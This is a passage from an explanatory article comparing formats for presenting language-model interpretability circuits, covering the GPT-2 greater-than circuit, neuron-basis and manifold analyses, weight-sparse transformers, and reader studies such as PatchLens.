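The accounts differ most over what the parts inside the MLPs do. Hanna and colleagues examined the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most had almost no effect on the task. Each important neuron promotes some answers and suppresses others, by an amount that depends on the start year, and the top ten together produce a rough comparison. Some of Goodfire's strongest features hardly depend on the start year. The top feature for the answer "18" promotes numbers above 12, especially those above 60, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 1790. Other features are so narrow that Goodfire compares them to entries in a lookup table.

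Part of this difference comes from expecting too much of a single unit. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it can't promote different answers for different start years. Hanna and colleagues conclude that no single neuron computes greater-than, and the same reasoning applies to transcoder features. Yet Goodfire's caption for the original heat maps describes individual neurons as showing "clear greater-than behavior".

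In an invented example with two such units, one is active for start years from 20 upwards and favours answers above 20, and the other does the same at 40. After 1750 both are active, and answers above 40 get the most support. After 1730 only the first is active, so the model may still output 25. Adding units with other cut-offs makes the comparison more precise.

The accounts also differ on which layers do the computation. Goodfire's top feature for "18" is in layer 8. Its feature numbers seem to follow layer order, and if so, all nine features it describes are in layers 7 to 9. But in the schematic, MLP 10 matters more to the output than MLP 8 or 9. Patching MLP 10's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 56%, compared with 28% for MLP 9 and 14% for MLP 8. The transcoder probably explains the discrepancy, because a cross-layer feature in layer 8 can write directly to the output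 of MLP 10. The schematic is more trustworthy on this point because its evidence comes from experiments on the original model.

Goodfire's choice of a single prompt matters too, because starting from 1711 favours features that respond to years near 11. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) provide some support for this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They chose features in MLP 10 by how much their activity varied over 100 start years, and these features respond to ranges of years and promote the years that follow. A handful of them recovered most of the model's performance, while matching this with neurons took many more. However, they used a per-layer transcoder, so the cleaner result may not be due to the prompts alone. Adding the 24th feature also made performance drop sharply, because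 that feature promoted every year equally. Adding a feature to a figure can therefore make its account of the task worse.

None of this settles how the MLPs compare two years. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer, and that the MLPs could be looking up which years they have memorised as later. Goodfire's narrow features would be consistent with that. The schematic and the graph therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the schematic doesn't describe how the MLPs make the comparison.

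### How the unit changes the picture

An author can also draw individual MLP neurons as the fine-grained units of a circuit, instead of features from a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and removing them nearly eliminated that preference. Circuits of learned features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

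Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons are also parts of the original model, so the graph needs no error nodes. The tracing method still holds attention patterns fixed, as ordinary attribution graphs do.

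The drawback is that the method returns many neurons, 257 for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They call the match striking because both the model and the units are different. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because they knew Anthropic's groups when they chose the neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in "say Austin" promotes words ending in "un". Steering experiments still support most of the groups, since steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

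A different problem arises when many features represent one quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In the attribution graph, features for the position in the current line and features for the width of the previous line together activate features for the space remaining. These combine with features for the next word to predict a line break.

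Ten features represent the position, each active over a range that overlaps with the next, such as about 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Drawn as boxes in a diagram, they would look like ten separate concepts. The researchers instead averaged the residual stream for each position from 1 to 150 characters. The averages formed a smooth curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features are like markers along this curve, and the relative activity of neighbouring features gives the positions in between.

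A drawing of the curve can also show an operation that the boxes hide. Certain attention heads rotate the position curve until it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for line width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

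Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by moving the model's representation along it, and this changed the point at which the model broke the line. Hanna and colleagues had also found the start years arranged in order in the input to the MLPs, but removing the dimensions that held this order barely affected GPT-2's answers. Plots of the two curves would look equally convincing, so each caption needs to state whether the model depends on the curve.

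Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of splitting a model into so many pieces a "complexity tax". The geometric account reduces this burden, but it takes a lot of researcher time and works best when the quantity is already known. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without looking at the attribution graph and made little progress. A graph can therefore help researchers find a mechanism even when a curve explains it better.

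### Changing the model so the drawing is nearly complete

Researchers can train a model that is simpler to draw instead of simplifying the drawing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

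Their clearest example is a circuit that closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight.

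The phrase "omit no detail" in the caption is nearly true for the task. The figure leaves out layers and attention paths that the task doesn't need. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model, so the figure doesn't show everything these components can do.

The researchers replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, and the model still did the task. Removing the circuit's own nodes severely damaged performance. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that the signal would become too weak in a long list. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

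Understanding each circuit took roughly one researcher-day, but the researchers examined only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Computing power is a larger limitation than researcher time. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team has struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

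They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. This suggests the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but not that they share the whole circuit.

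Sparse models may also bring back explanations based on weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. An interactive article could then use weights to explain the circuits of a small language model, as *Distill* did for InceptionV1.

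### The formats side by side

The table compares typical examples of each format for ordinary models.

| | Schematic | Interactive article | Supernode write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box means | A class of heads, or a whole MLP | One feature, with a picture of what it detects | A group of features with a similar role on the prompt |
| An arrow means | Information flow that matters for the task | The strength of a connection | The combined contribution of one group to another |
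| Scope | A task, over a set of sentences | The weights, for every input | One prompt |
| What it drops | Differences within a box, strengths of connections, often the MLPs | Small weights and features nobody studied | Errors, pruned and inactive features, the reasons for attention |
| How authors measure the loss | Recovered performance and knockout completeness | Rebuilding the neurons by hand, though rarely | Graph completeness and replacement scores, usually before grouping |
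| What a reader can check | The experiments, if the code is public | The weights themselves, including those of other neurons | The paths in the full graph and the reported steering results |
| Cost to the author | Many patching experiments, but a simple drawing | Months of study for some circuits, plus custom figures | Training a transcoder, grouping features and running steering tests |
| Cost to the reader | Minutes to read, much longer to verify | Time to explore, which many readers won't spend | Minutes for the diagram, an hour or more for the full graph |

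Automated methods such as the one in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* are making the grouping much less laborious, but checking whether the groups are right still takes experiments.

### What tests with readers have found

No study seems to compare the three formats directly. The nearest evidence comes from tools that teach people how language models work.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a research background try two interpretability techniques on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The logit lens converts the residual stream at each layer into the tokens it is closest to. Activation patching copies the model's state from one prompt into another. For example, a user might drag a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum and see the answer change from "Rome" to "Paris".

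The researchers randomly assigned people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a transformer. The final analysis covered 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 of whom used PatchLens. After the session, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
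| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble navigating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

The difference in correct answers between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may have a real advantage. One question also used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons didn't teach.

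The difference in prompt writing is much larger, but PatchLens also encourages it more. It shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest trying one of your own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Many PatchLens users reused a question from the lessons with their own subject filled in, which suggests that a good worked example can teach readers what to try next.

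PatchLens users also rated their understanding higher than their test results on six of the nine learning objectives, while the other group did so on one. Lincroft and colleagues treat this as a descriptive pattern, but it is a reason for caution about judging a diagram by whether readers say they understand it.

Ordinary research figures can be hard for outsiders to understand. In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, ten were slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps, and the group struggled to connect a grid of layers and tokens to the residual stream. Both greater-than papers rely on heat maps to explain what happens inside the MLPs.

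Other studies give mixed evidence on whether interaction itself helps readers understand. Lincroft and colleagues summarise an earlier test in which users of Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos. Another team compared interactive articles with static PDFs on four topics. The interactive versions improved understanding of three topics, but on the fourth, language models, performance declined in every group, including the one that got no tutorial.

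Two papers on image models tested circuit explanations with people. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) surveyed 33 participants to find out whether its visualisations gave useful insight into the model. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), six people checked the meanings the researchers had assigned to the circuits' intermediate steps. This kind of check can catch a bad label, but it doesn't test whether a reader can use the diagram to understand the model.

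To compare the formats directly, researchers could present one mechanism in all three and ask readers to predict the model's output on new prompts. The greater-than circuit would suit this test, because a reader who understood its limits might predict that the model wrongly gives a later year when a prompt states the year a war ended and the model must fill in the year it started.

### Matching the format to the case

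If a mechanism depends on where the model attends, a schematic of attention heads is usually the best starting point. An ordinary attribution graph can miss the decisive step, as it did with "Aunt Sally". Naming one head beside an arrow in the graph doesn't necessarily fix this, because a single edge may depend on dozens of attention components, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* points out. The author also needs to measure how much that head contributes.

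A supernode write-up with steering tests suits a claim about one prompt, and the figure's title should name the prompt. A claim about how a model compares years in general needs experiments over many start years, as in the schematic. The joint replication introduced by Lindsey and colleagues also proposes merging graphs from different prompts, but leaves the method to future work.

Interactive articles make the most sense when the weights have a regular pattern that readers can see, as the curve detectors do, and when someone has time to build the figures. A continuous quantity such as a character count is easier to follow as a curve than as ten boxes, provided that interventions show the model uses it. A weight-sparse model may be worth using when near-complete understanding matters more than capability, for example in studying a basic algorithm.

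Readers outside the field need a static diagram with few boxes, ordinary words in place of layer numbers, and one example worked through in full. The caption should state the most important limitation. An interactive version may exclude some readers. Goodfire's graph, for instance, doesn't work on phones.

One publication can also combine formats. For the greater-than behaviour, the schematic would make a good main figure because it covers all the start years and is backed by stronger tests. A panel beside the MLP boxes could show a few neurons and how their effects add up. A useful second panel would show Goodfire's features, labelled as coming from a replacement model and a single prompt about 1711.
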